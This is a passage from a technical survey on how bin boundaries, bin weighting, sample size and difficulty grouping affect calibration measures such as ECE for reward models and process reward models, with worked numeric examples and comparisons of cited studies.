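The change in base rate does not explain all of this, because the model's stated confidence did not reflect all the information it had about which answers were right. Its confidence was concentrated on a few values, and the three most common covered an average of 68% of its answers on the mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2026 its AUROC was 0.94, so it ranked its right answers above its wrong ones very reliably and had the information to lower its confidence in the wrong ones much further. Its ECE there was almost identical to its ECE on MinervaMath, where its AUROC was only 0.62.

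Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the model's behavior before RLCR, when it stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model produces, so low values stayed rare. They add a stage before RLCR, called CalibSFT, which trains the model on examples with confidence values spread evenly across the scale. The target confidence for each answer is the average of that answer's outcome and the success rate of 50 sampled answers to the same question.

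With this stage, the ECE fell by about half on both MATH-500 and MinervaMath, while accuracy on each changed by less than half a point. Because the benchmarks were about as hard for the model as before, their difficulty mix can't have made the eliminated error unavoidable. Confidence had to rise on one benchmark and fall on the other, which a constant shift in log odds could not have done. The model had to learn to respond more strongly to differences between problems and between answers.

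## How bin boundaries and bin weights change the conclusion

Two analysts can run the same reward model on the same solutions and still report gaps of opposite sign, because they may choose different boundaries for difficulty groups or score bins. For score bins, they also choose how much each bin counts towards the total.

### Cut points and quartiles for difficulty

On problems with pass rate p, the 80/20 verifier has a gap of 0.32 − 0.64p, so the gap of any difficulty group depends only on the group's mean pass rate. Suppose pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an analyst defines "medium" problems as those with pass rates from 0.2 to 0.6, the mean pass rate is 0.4 and the verifier looks overconfident by 0.064. If another analyst defines "medium" as 0.4 to 0.8, half of the problems are the same, but the mean is 0.6 and the verifier looks underconfident by 0.064.

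Splitting the problems into quarters of equal size makes the cut points depend on the dataset's difficulty mix. The next table shows results for the same verifier, with its scores unchanged, on an easy dataset and a hard one. Their pass rates follow the distributions Beta(4, 1) and Beta(1, 4), respectively, which are mirror images of each other.

| Dataset | Base rate | Group | Pass rates in group | Mean pass rate | Signed gap |
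|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | hardest quarter | 0 to 0.71 | 0.57 | −0.04 |
| Hard | 0.2 | easiest quarter | 0.29 to 1 | 0.43 | +0.04 |

The hardest quartile of the easy dataset is easier than the easiest quartile of the hard dataset. So if one paper reports slight underconfidence on the first of these quartiles and another reports slight overconfidence on the second, their findings about the reward model may be fully consistent.

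The verifier is also miscalibrated on the easy dataset, which the gap of −0.04 in the hardest quarter doesn't show. Its scores are calibrated for a base rate of 0.5, but the dataset's base rate is 0.8, so they are too low overall. Correcting for this raises the two scores from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.50 and makes the verifier calibrated on that dataset, but the gap in the hardest quarter becomes +0.17. A developer who judged the correction by that quarter alone would reject it, even though the new gap comes from grouping calibrated scores by pass rate.

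Fixed cut points keep their meaning across datasets better than quartiles do, but they can leave some groups almost empty. In two datasets of 500 problems each, about 342 problems in the hard dataset have a pass rate below 0.25, compared with two in the easy one. These groups still differ somewhat, with mean pass rates of 0.11 and 0.20 and verifier gaps of +0.25 and +0.19, respectively. Readers can compare such results only if the analyst reports each group's size and mean pass rate along with its gap.

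### Where "high confidence" begins

Score bins have the same problem. Suppose a reward model's scores fall into three groups with equal numbers of solutions.

| Score | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 |

An analyst who wants to know whether the reward model is overconfident when it gives high scores must first decide which scores are high.

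| "High confidence" means | Mean score | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.6 | 0.783 | 0.750 | +0.033 |
| above 0.7 | 0.850 | 0.875 | −0.025 |
| above 0.9 | 0.950 | 0.900 | +0.050 |

The sign changes twice as the threshold rises. All three answers are correct, and the useful one depends on how the developer uses the scores. If a system accepts every solution that scores above 0.7, the gap of −0.025 means that slightly more of the accepted solutions are correct than their scores predict. That gap does not describe a system that accepts only solutions above 0.9. If no decision depends on the threshold, an analyst can easily choose one that gives the preferred sign, so the analyst should fix the threshold before anyone looks at the outcomes.

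Wide bins also hide errors. With a separate bin for each score, ECE is (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.10. With one bin for everything above 0.6, it is only 0.033, because the underconfidence at 0.75 cancels part of the overconfidence on either side. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also warns that opposite errors within a bin can cancel. If solutions scored 0.6 and 0.8 are equally common and both succeed 70% of the time, their errors cancel completely in a single bin that covers both.

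*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) describes binned error as the error of a different predictor, one that replaces each score with the average score in its bin. That predictor can be perfectly calibrated even when the original is not.

Merging two bins can never raise the ECE of a given set of solutions, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. But merging can raise the average calibration error, even though the merged bin provides less information. Suppose one bin has 10 solutions and no gap, and another has 90 solutions and a gap of +0.30. The ECE is 0.27 and the average calibration error is 0.15. After the bins are merged, both are 0.27.

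### Two weightings of the same scores

Park and colleagues report both measures for the same scores. They tested an open PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with six policies on 500 MATH problems (MATH500) and the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Each policy generated eight solutions per problem and continued every partial solution eight times.

They then recalibrated the PRM by fine-tuning it on success rates from 500 other MATH problems. The recalibrated PRM predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate, and the results below use the median. Each arrow runs from the original PRM to the recalibrated one. The pass rates are averages over the dataset.

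| Dataset | Policy | Pass rate | Brier score | ECE | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.23 | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.279 → 0.184 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.205 → 0.121 | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.237 → 0.188 |
| MATH500 | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.154 → 0.127 | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.155 → 0.146 |
| MATH500 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.101 → 0.082 | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.098 → 0.123 |
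| MATH500 | R1-Llama-8B | 0.67 | 0.161 → 0.089 | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.131 → 0.109 |
| MATH500 | R1-Qwen-7B | 0.76 | 0.148 → 0.083 | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.110 → 0.113 |
| AIME | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.004 | 0.194 → 0.003 | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.492 → 0.131 |
| AIME | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.027 | 0.227 → 0.041 | 0.284 → 0.078 | 0.458 → 0.399 |
| AIME | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.093 | 0.330 → 0.073 | 0.401 → 0.087 | 0.394 → 0.289 |
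| AIME | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.089 | 0.289 → 0.072 | 0.355 → 0.098 | 0.389 → 0.283 |
| AIME | R1-Llama-8B | 0.078 | 0.385 → 0.078 | 0.476 → 0.076 | 0.361 → 0.157 |
| AIME | R1-Qwen-7B | 0.141 | 0.414 → 0.069 | 0.508 → 0.069 | 0.368 → 0.126 |

On AIME before recalibration, ECE and average calibration error rank the six policies in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.89. The PRM's ECE is lowest for Llama-3.2-1B (0.236) and highest for R1-Qwen-7B (0.508), but its average calibration error is highest for Llama-3.2-1B.

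On their project page, Park and colleagues write that miscalibration is particularly severe for weaker models and for challenging problems. On AIME, average calibration error is higher for weaker models, but ECE is lower. For Llama-3.2-1B, ECE is also lower on AIME than on MATH500, so by that measure the PRM is better calibrated on the harder problems. The Brier score is lower on AIME too, while average calibration error rises from 0.279 on MATH500 to 0.492 on AIME.

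#### What each measure responds to on AIME

Park and colleagues also report a "positive" Brier score, which counts only overestimates. On AIME, it makes up at least 96% of the ordinary Brier score for every policy before recalibration, so nearly all of the error is overconfidence. ECE is therefore close to the gap between the PRM's mean score and the pass rate.

If the bins had equal width from 0 to 1, their midpoints would average 0.5, however many bins there were. If every bin were also occupied and overconfident, average calibration error would be about 0.5 minus the average success rate of the bins. The next table uses the policy's pass rate for that success rate, which is accurate if the PRM's scores barely separate good partial solutions from bad ones on these problems.

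| Policy on AIME | ECE | Implied mean score | 0.5 − pass rate | Reported average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.236 | 0.24 | 0.496 | 0.492 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.284 | 0.31 | 0.473 | 0.458 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.355 | 0.44 | 0.412 | 0.389 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.401 | 0.49 | 0.407 | 0.394 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.476 | 0.55 | 0.422 | 0.361 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.508 | 0.65 | 0.359 | 0.368 |

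The last two columns differ by less than 0.025 for five of the six policies. This suggests that average calibration error on AIME mostly measures how rarely the policy succeeds and is a poor measure of the PRM. Llama-3.2-1B almost never solves an AIME problem, so any PRM that used the whole scale would get an error of about 0.5, even if it gave high scores to only a few of Llama's partial solutions.

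ECE, by contrast, depends on how often the PRM gives those high scores. The PRM's scores seem to reflect the poor quality of Llama-3.2-1B's work, since its partial solutions averaged about 0.24, compared with 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B. This counts in the PRM's favor under ECE. For a developer who wants to know how wrong a typical score is, ECE is the better guide to these results.

#### A coincidence on MATH500

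Before recalibration, the two measures on MATH500 are identical to four decimal places for all six policies. After recalibration they differ for every policy, and on AIME they always differ. The reason is unclear because Park and colleagues don't state the number of bins or their edges in the main text or appendices.

If every bin holds the same number of solutions, weighting bins by count is the same as weighting them equally, so the measures are identical. Drawing bins this way for each set of scores would make the measures match everywhere, which they don't. The pattern could arise if the bin edges were fitted to each policy's original MATH500 scores and then kept for the other comparisons, or if a column was copied by mistake.

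The choice of calibration measure affects the claim that recalibration consistently improves the PRM. For Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, ECE improves from 0.098 to 0.086, but average calibration error worsens from 0.098 to 0.123. The two measures also move in opposite directions for R1-Qwen-7B, though by less, and both improve in the other ten combinations of policy and dataset. If the starting average calibration error of 0.098 for Qwen-2.5-7B is a copying error, we can't tell whether that measure got worse. The ECE and Brier results don't depend on that number, and both improve in all twelve combinations.

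#### A few solutions can dominate an equal-weight average

Suppose a PRM gives 980 partial solutions a score of 0.05, and 5% of them succeed. It gives another 20 a score of 0.95, and none succeed. ECE is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, and average calibration error is (0 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.475. Without the 20 high scores, both errors would be 0. Something similar probably explains why the recalibrated result for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME has an ECE of 0.078 but an average calibration error of 0.399.

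Rare errors can still matter. If a system stops sampling at the first score above 0.9, only those 20 partial solutions trigger the decision, and they all fail. The gap in that bin is more useful to the system's developer than an average over all bins, which dilutes it under either weighting.

Qiao and colleagues report the same measures, and on two of their four benchmarks the PRMs rank differently by ECE than by average calibration error. BetaPRM predicts a beta distribution for the success rate instead of a single number. On MathVision, it had the highest ECE of the four PRMs (0.378), but its average calibration error (0.282) was slightly lower than that of the other two baseline PRMs. The difference of 0.003 from the standard PRM is well within the variation between training runs.

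The reversal on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images, is more convincing. There, BetaPRM was slightly worse than the standard PRM by ECE (0.276 against 0.270) but clearly better by average calibration error (0.190 against 0.216). Qiao and colleagues' own method had the lowest error by both measures on all four benchmarks, so their main result does not depend on how the bins are weighted.

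Two papers can both report ECE but weight their bins differently. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra et al., 2022) defines a version of ECE that weights each bin by its width. If the bins have equal width and none is empty, this is the same as average calibration error. With such bins, Llama-3.2-1B's ECE on the AIME scores would be 0.492 under this definition, about twice the ECE that Park and colleagues report.

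### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Equal-width bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, are easy to compare across datasets, but some may hold very few solutions. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids them for this reason. It tests a language model on questions with four options, where a good model rarely has a confidence below 0.25, so the lowest bins would be empty or unreliable. Instead, it sorts the predictions by confidence and cuts the list into bins of equal size. A standard formula, the Sturges rule, sets the number of bins from the number of predictions N:

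number of bins = log₂ N + 1, rounded up, with a minimum of 5.

This gives 11 bins for 1,000 predictions and only 18 for 100,000. More data therefore makes each bin's gap more precise but hardly reduces the cancellation within the bin.

Equal-count bins also make ECE and average calibration error the same, because every bin has the same weight. However, some bins can become very wide. If 90% of the scores on a hard dataset are below 0.1, then nine of ten equal-count bins lie below 0.1 and the last one covers 0.1 to 1. Opposite errors at 0.3 and 0.8 would cancel in that bin. The bin edges also change from one dataset to another, as the edges of difficulty quartiles do, so "the top bin" can cover different scores in two datasets. Many reward models also give exactly the same score to large numbers of solutions, which cannot be divided evenly among bins without an arbitrary rule for ties.

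Nixon and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, tested how much the number of bins affects which recalibration method looks best. They ranked several methods on an image classifier, using different numbers of bins. The rankings agreed more with equal-count bins (mean rank correlation 0.59) than with equal-width bins (0.37). Even with a correlation of 0.59, the method that looks best can depend on the number of bins.

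They also found that when they tuned a recalibration method's parameter by minimising different calibration measures, the resulting ECE depended mostly on how closely the chosen measure resembled ECE. A recalibrated reward model can therefore score well on ECE partly because its developer tuned it with the same bins and weights.

### Why ECE is too high in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated reward model has an ECE above zero in any finite sample. In a bin with 20 solutions scored 0.8, we expect 16 to be correct, but there may be 14 or 18 by chance. Either result is a gap of 0.10, and because ECE ignores the sign, random gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

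For a calibrated score, the success rate in a bin with n_b independent solutions has a standard deviation of √(v_b / n_b), where v_b is the average of r(1 − r) over the scores in the bin. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so

expected ECE ≈ 0.8 × Σ_b (n_b / N) × √(v_b / n_b).

With equal-count bins and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is about 0.31 × √(number of bins / N). The table shows the resulting ECE for a perfectly calibrated reward model.

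| Solutions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

More bins reduce the cancellation of real errors but add noise, so no number of bins is best for every dataset. The values in the table are also too low for data with several solutions per problem, because solutions to the same problem are not independent. Several of the ECE values for reward models in earlier sections came from about 1,000 answers. For example, Agnihotri and Kapoor's ECE of 0.048 on 1,024 MATH answers is not far above the 0.03 that a calibrated score would get with ten bins and evenly spread scores.

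Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias with simulations based on real image classifiers, where they knew the true calibration error. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, which makes sense because chance can only enlarge a gap of zero, while it is as likely to shrink a large gap as to enlarge it. The bias therefore overstates the error of well-calibrated models more than that of poorly calibrated ones, and they found that this can lead a developer to choose the wrong recalibration method. Equal-count bins gave more accurate estimates than equal-width bins for every binned measure they tested.

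They also propose choosing the number of bins from the data, by adding bins as long as the success rate never falls from one bin to the next. A fall suggests that the bins are so small that the analyst is measuring noise. With this rule, the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of bins, but the rule assumes that higher scores go with higher success rates.

#### The effect on difficulty groups

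The bias is a particular problem for analysts who calculate ECE separately for each difficulty group. Suppose a dataset has 500 problems with one scored solution each, and the reward model is perfectly calibrated. With ten bins, the expected ECE is about 0.04 for the whole dataset. For a random fifth of the problems, it is about 0.10 because the sample is smaller.

The bias also differs between groups of equal size. In a group of 100 solutions with scores near 0.5, v_b is 0.25 and the expected ECE is about 0.13. In a group of the same size with scores near 0.05, v_b is about 0.05 and the expected ECE is also about 0.05. A reward model that is calibrated within every group would therefore appear worst calibrated on problems of medium difficulty. An analyst can check for this by simulating outcomes from the scores, as in the test for reused samples, to estimate the ECE that noise alone would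 produce in each group.

Average calibration error is even more sensitive, because a bin with four solutions counts as much as one with 4,000. If four solutions each have a perfectly calibrated score of 0.5, the expected absolute gap between the score and the observed fraction correct is still 0.19, purely by chance. Park and colleagues reduce some of this noise by sampling repeated continuations, but they use only 60 AIME problems, which limits what the sparse bins can show.

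#### Subtracting the expected noise

The bias is easier to remove from squared gaps than from absolute ones. On average, the squared gap in a bin is too large by the variance of the success rate, which the data can estimate. With s for the bin's score and y for its observed success rate, the corrected value is

(s − y)² − y(1 − y) / (n_b − 1).

In the bin with 20 solutions scored 0.8, 14 are correct, so the squared gap is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the estimated noise is 0.7 × 0.3 / 19 = 0.011. The corrected value is −0.001, so a gap of 0.10 in a bin of this size is no larger than chance would produce. The analyst should keep the negative value when averaging over bins, even though a true squared error cannot be negative, because replacing it with zero would bring back the upward bias.

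*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar et al., 2019) shows that estimating the squared error to a given accuracy with B bins takes a number of samples proportional to B without this correction, but proportional to √B with it. Going from 25 bins to 100 therefore quadruples the number of samples needed without the correction and only doubles it with the correction. The paper's guarantee requires every bin to hold at least half of an equal share of the data, which equal-count bins do but equal-width bins often don't.

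*Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), a paper on medical predictions, derives a correction of this kind and notes that in one case it is identical to an estimator meteorologists published in 2012. On synthetic data with no true calibration error, the corrected estimates were closer to zero than the uncorrected ones.

The correction removes noise, but when a reward model gives continuous scores, opposite errors within a bin still offset each other before the gap is squared. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case because it applies to models that give a single score per bin. The formula also assumes that solutions are independent, so it subtracts too little when a bin holds several solutions to the same problem.

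### Measures without chosen bins

No method of estimating ECE, with or without bins, can avoid these errors in general. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that if scores can take any value in some interval, then for every method there are datasets on which its average estimate is far from the true error, however large the sample. This happens because exact scores rarely repeat, so the data contain only one or two outcomes for each. To learn anything about the success rate at a score of 0.731, we have to assume that it resembles the rates at nearby scores, and bins are only one way to make that assumption.

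#### Isotonic reliability curves

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) uses a different assumption, that the success rate never falls as the score rises, to determine the bins from the data. Its method, isotonic regression, starts with a separate bin for each score, in ascending order. Whenever a bin has a lower success rate than the one before it, the method merges the two, and it continues until the rate no longer falls from one bin to the next.

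For the ten solutions from the first section, the success rate is 0 at scores of 0.1 and 0.2, 1 for the single solution at 0.4, and 0 again at 0.6 and 0.7, so the method merges the solutions from 0.4 to 0.7. The rate is 1 at 0.8 but only 2/3 at 0.9, so the method also merges the solutions at those two scores.

| Scores in bin | Solutions | Mean score | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
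| 0.1 to 0.2 | 3 | 0.13 | 0 | +0.13 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | +0.23 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 | +0.13 |

With a single cut at 0.5, the low bin had a gap of −0.05, so the reward model looked slightly underconfident for low scores. With isotonic bins, it looked overconfident in every bin. The difference comes from one correct solution scored 0.4, which the cut at 0.5 had grouped with the lowest scores. Ten solutions are too few to say which result is right, but isotonic binning does not require the analyst to choose a cut point.

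Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the resulting curve approaches the true one as the sample grows. In small samples, isotonic regression still follows some of the noise, so even a calibrated reward model gets an uneven curve. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) therefore shows the curves with either consistency bands, which mark where the curve would probably lie if the scores were calibrated, or confidence bands, which mark where the true success rates probably lie.

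Isotonic regression cannot show a real fall in the success rate at high scores. Suppose equally many solutions score 0.75 and 0.95, with success rates of 0.90 and 0.70. Isotonic regression merges them and reports 0.80 for both, so the gaps (score minus success rate) appear as −0.05 and +0.15 instead of −0.15 and +0.25. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out that such a fall appears as a flat stretch in the curve, which still indicates poor calibration. A long flat stretch at the top of a reward model's scale is worth checking by hand, because it may mean the policy has found wrong solutions that score highly.

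Isotonic regression can also correct scores, by replacing each one with the fitted success rate. Park and colleagues tried this on their PRM, along with a method that uses fixed bins and one that rescales all scores with a single parameter. Fine-tuning worked better than all three, especially on AIME. They explain that these methods make the same correction to all partial solutions with the same score, whereas a fine-tuned PRM can also use the type of question and the position of the step.

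#### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid grouping altogether. They sort the n solutions by score and add up the differences between outcome and score, starting with the lowest score:

C_k = (1/n) × Σ_{j ≤ k} (Z_j − r_j).

The plot of this running total against k/n falls where the reward model is overconfident and rises where the model is underconfident. If the model is calibrated, the line is roughly level. The slope between any two points is the negative of the average signed gap for the solutions between them.

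In the example with scores of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.95, the total falls to −0.050 after the first group, rises to −0.017 after the second and ends at −0.033. The gap above any threshold can be calculated from two points on the graph. Above 0.7, for instance, the total changes from −0.050 to −0.033 over two thirds of the solutions, so the slope is +0.025 and the gap is −0.025. Someone with the graph can check every definition of "high confidence" at once, and an analyst can't hide an inconvenient one. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) gives an example in which such a graph showed a sudden change in calibration at one point of the scale that was hard to see in ordinary binned diagrams.

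The Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure summarises the graph by its largest distance from zero, and the Kuiper measure by the difference between its highest and lowest points, including the starting point at zero. Both are 0.05 in the example. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022) describes how to convert them into significance levels. With 100 independent solutions in each group, a calibrated reward model would reach a distance of 0.05 by chance about 5% of the time, so the evidence of miscalibration is borderline.

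*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports tests on synthetic data in which the cumulative measures separated calibrated from miscalibrated classifiers as the sample grew, while ECE did not. ECE can fail this way if the number of bins grows in proportion to the sample, because the noise in each bin does not shrink.

Errors can also cancel in the two summary numbers. If a reward model switches often between overconfidence and underconfidence, the running total stays near zero. The example has an average error of 0.10 but a Kuiper measure of only 0.05. The measures are therefore most sensitive to errors that keep the same sign over a long range of scores, and these errors also matter most to a developer who uses thresholds.

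#### Comparing neighbouring scores

Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, detects errors that alternate in sign, unless they alternate from one solution to the next. It sorts the solutions by score, multiplies each solution's difference Z − r by the next solution's, and averages the products. If the solutions are independent and the score is calibrated, the expected value is zero, so the measure has no upward bias. If the score is too high for two neighbours, or too low for both, their expected product is positive.

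If the scores varied slightly around 0.65, 0.75 and 0.95, rankECE would be about (0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²) / 3 = 0.012 in a large sample. Its square root is 0.11, close to the ECE of 0.10 with three bins. Chatterjee and Barber prove that on average rankECE never exceeds the true mean squared gap. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, unless the gap rises and falls many times along the scale.

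That proof assumes independent solutions, an assumption that matters a great deal for reward models. In the four-type example, the problem-level score is calibrated, and problems that score 0.3 have pass rates of 0.1 or 0.5. Suppose each problem's score differs very slightly from the others and the policy generates eight solutions to each problem. Sorting by score then puts all eight solutions to a problem side by side. Each problem's pass rate is 0.2 above or below its score, so the residuals (outcome minus score) of two solutions to the same problem have an expected product of 0.2² = 0.04. Seven of every eight neighbouring pairs come from the same problem, so rankECE is about 0.035. This would suggest a typical error of 0.19, even though the score is perfectly calibrated.

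An analyst can avoid this by using one solution per problem, or by multiplying only differences that come from different problems. The bands around isotonic curves and the significance levels for cumulative graphs also need adjusting when problems have several solutions. Resampling whole problems, as is done for the confidence intervals of difficulty groups, makes these adjustments without new theory.

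## Difficulty measures that do not use the scored policy's own results

Splitting the samples keeps the same luck from affecting both the difficulty groups and the measured calibration, but the groups still depend on the policy's pass rate, and a calibrated reward model can show gaps across such groups. An analyst can instead take difficulty from human labels, facts about the problem, other models, an older version of the policy or a forecast. These methods all avoid grouping solutions by their own results, but some still sort problems by information the reward model could not have had.

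### Human difficulty levels

Difficulty levels such as MATH's 1 to 5 are assigned from annotators' judgments or exam records without using a language model, so chance variation in the policy's sampled answers cannot affect them. They correlate with the policy's success rate only to the extent that people and models find the same problems hard.

A reward model can largely infer a problem's difficulty for humans from the problem itself. Lugoloobi and colleagues used language models' activations to predict difficulty ratings that were based on students' results, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Even a simple predictor that used only the words in the problem reached 0.72 to 0.74.

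Human difficulty levels agree less well with what models find hard. In *FinExam-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 10,198 practice questions for the CFA (investment management) and FRM (financial risk) professional qualifications. Exam stage was only weakly associated with difficulty for the models (Cramér's V = 0.174, on a scale from 0 to 1). All 17 models did worse on CFA Level II than on Level III, the final stage.

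However, many of the questions were missing a table or case description they relied on. On the 7,625 complete questions, 14 of the 17 models did better on Level II than on Level III, and all 17 did best on Level I. So the incomplete questions caused part of the apparent disagreement between people and models.

An analyst will find smaller gaps when human levels are more weakly linked to pass rates. Suppose pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and human levels account for 10% of their variance. A constant score of 0.5 ignores difficulty, yet its gaps would have a standard deviation of only 0.09 across levels, compared with 0.29 across exact pass rates. Small gaps by MATH level are therefore weak evidence that a reward model adjusts for difficulty.

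### Properties fixed before any model runs

*Bio-VQA* is a benchmark of questions about images of organisms. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted its naming questions by how many images of the correct species, genus or other category the source collection holds. The third with the most images are Easy and the third with the fewest are Hard. This grouping requires only image counts and a reason to think that rare organisms are harder to name, so it does not depend on any evaluated model's results.

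But the count depends on the correct answer, which the model doesn't know. Suppose 70% of photographs with a certain appearance show a common warbler and 30% show a rare one, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two. A calibrated model answers "common warbler" each time with a confidence of 0.7. It is always right on the photographs in the Easy group, a gap of −0.3, and always wrong on those in the Hard group, a gap of +0.7.

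Another part of the benchmark tests whether models can tell if two photographs show the same animal. The hard pairs are either different animals that look alike or the same animal looking different, and 17 of 18 models scored below chance on them. These pairs are a good test of whether a model can find identifying marks but a poor test of calibration, because they were chosen using the correct answer. If 80% of look-alike pairs in ordinary use show the same animal, a model that can judge only general appearance should assign a 0.8 probability to a match. It would then be wrong on every look-alike pair in the hard group, because those pairs all show different animals.

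For mathematics and code, the topic and length of a problem are safe difficulty measures because both can be determined from the reward model's input. The length of the reference solution is less clearly safe, since it may contain information that the problem does not.

### Pass rates of other models

Results from a panel of other models give a closer estimate of what models find hard, but getting them requires an answer key and running every panel model on every question. Lin and colleagues had each model answer each question once. For each question, they averaged the results separately for the ten models they reached through an online service and the seven they ran themselves, then took the mean of the two averages as the question's score. They labeled questions with a score of at least 2/3 Easy and those with a score of at most 1/3 Hard. The table compares this rule with two others they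 tried.

| Weighting of the 17 models | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online and local averages, half each (adopted) | 6,578 | 2,183 | 1,437 |
| Every model equal | 6,826 | 2,025 | 1,347 |
| Online, open general-purpose and open finance models, a third each | 6,757 | 1,714 | 1,727 |

The last rule makes the Hard group 28% larger than equal weights do, but the order of the questions hardly changes. Both alternatives have rank correlations above 0.99 with the adopted score. Scores from random halves of the panel correlate less closely, at 0.82 on average, partly because each half has only eight or nine answers per question.

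Lin and colleagues report each model's accuracy by difficulty, using the other 16 models' results to group the questions. This prevents a model's lucky or unlucky answers from affecting its own groups. The groups still aren't independent of the model's mistakes, because models tend to make the same ones. The CFA questions have three options and the FRM questions four, so random guessing would get about 32% of the Hard group right. Gemini-3.1-Pro got 34.7%, and the other 16 models all did worse than guessing, even though no model's own answers were used to select its Hard questions.

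The models often chose the same wrong option. On Hard questions with complete text, a median of 92% of the wrong answers were the same option, compared with about 61% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Sorting questions by other models' failures therefore also sorts them, less strongly, by the scored policy's failures, so a calibrated reward model can still look overconfident on the Hard group.

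Faulty questions also end up in the Hard group. Of its 1,437 questions, 1,065 lacked material needed to answer them. Reviewers had corrected 36 answer keys in the whole benchmark before the models ran, but any wrong key they missed would probably make most strong models fail, which would put the question in the Hard group. A reward model that recognised the right answer to such a question would then look overconfident.

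Pass rates under the same difficulty label also differ between policies. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 82% of its Medium questions correctly, while Fin-R1-7B, a small finance model, answered 25%. At these pass rates, the 80/20 verifier from earlier sections would have gaps of −0.21 and +0.16, respectively.

### An earlier version of the policy

During training, the starting policy is a convenient substitute for the current one. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used this starting policy, the base model, to check whether its trained policies wrote longer solutions to harder problems. The base model answered 20 problems from each of five mathematics benchmarks, ten times per problem. The paper defined difficulty as one minus the base model's pass rate, divided the problems into five groups by difficulty, and compared the trained policies on those groups.

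When problems are grouped by a policy's results before training, the trained policies' answers are new samples, so the luck that placed a problem in its group does not carry over to them. The effect of selecting by pass rate still carries over, because a trained policy and the policy it was trained from mostly struggle with the same problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor chose their 1,758 hard problems this way.

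Such groups also become outdated as the policy trains. Suppose a hard group's mean pass rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 during training. The 80/20 verifier's gap on that group then falls from +0.256 to 0. Someone tracking the gap could conclude that the reward model had stopped being overconfident on hard problems, when only the policy had changed. Some of the apparent rise in pass rate would also be regression to the mean. If pass rates are evenly spread from 0 to 1, problems that the base model failed ten times out of ten have a true mean pass rate of 0.083, so the group would seem to improve by 8 percentage points without any training.

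### Forecasts of difficulty

The predictors that Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted to activations require access to the policy's internals and training problems with measured success rates. They can assign a new problem to a difficulty group without samples or an answer key, so the assignment cannot depend on luck in that problem's outcomes. Each predictor is specific to one policy and can become outdated if that policy is trained further.

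Its predictions agree moderately with pass rates. On competition problems, the rank correlation between predicted and measured success was 0.64 for two Qwen2.5-Math models. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the model reasoned for longer. The word-based predictor's correlation was 0.47 for the Qwen models and fell from 0.42 to 0.25 for GPT-OSS-20B.

Measurement noise may account for part of the fall, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rates from five samples per problem. If its pass rates followed the Beta(4, 1) distribution used earlier for an easy dataset, even the exact pass rates would correlate at only about 0.71 with five-sample rates. Predicted difficulty still forecast the model's failures better than human ratings did at every level of reasoning effort.

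The variety of the policy's answers is another forecast of difficulty. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, sample solutions in rounds and group them by final answer. They stop early if there are few distinct answers, which they take as a sign that the problem is easy. The method needs several samples per problem from the policy being scored, but it doesn't use their correctness.

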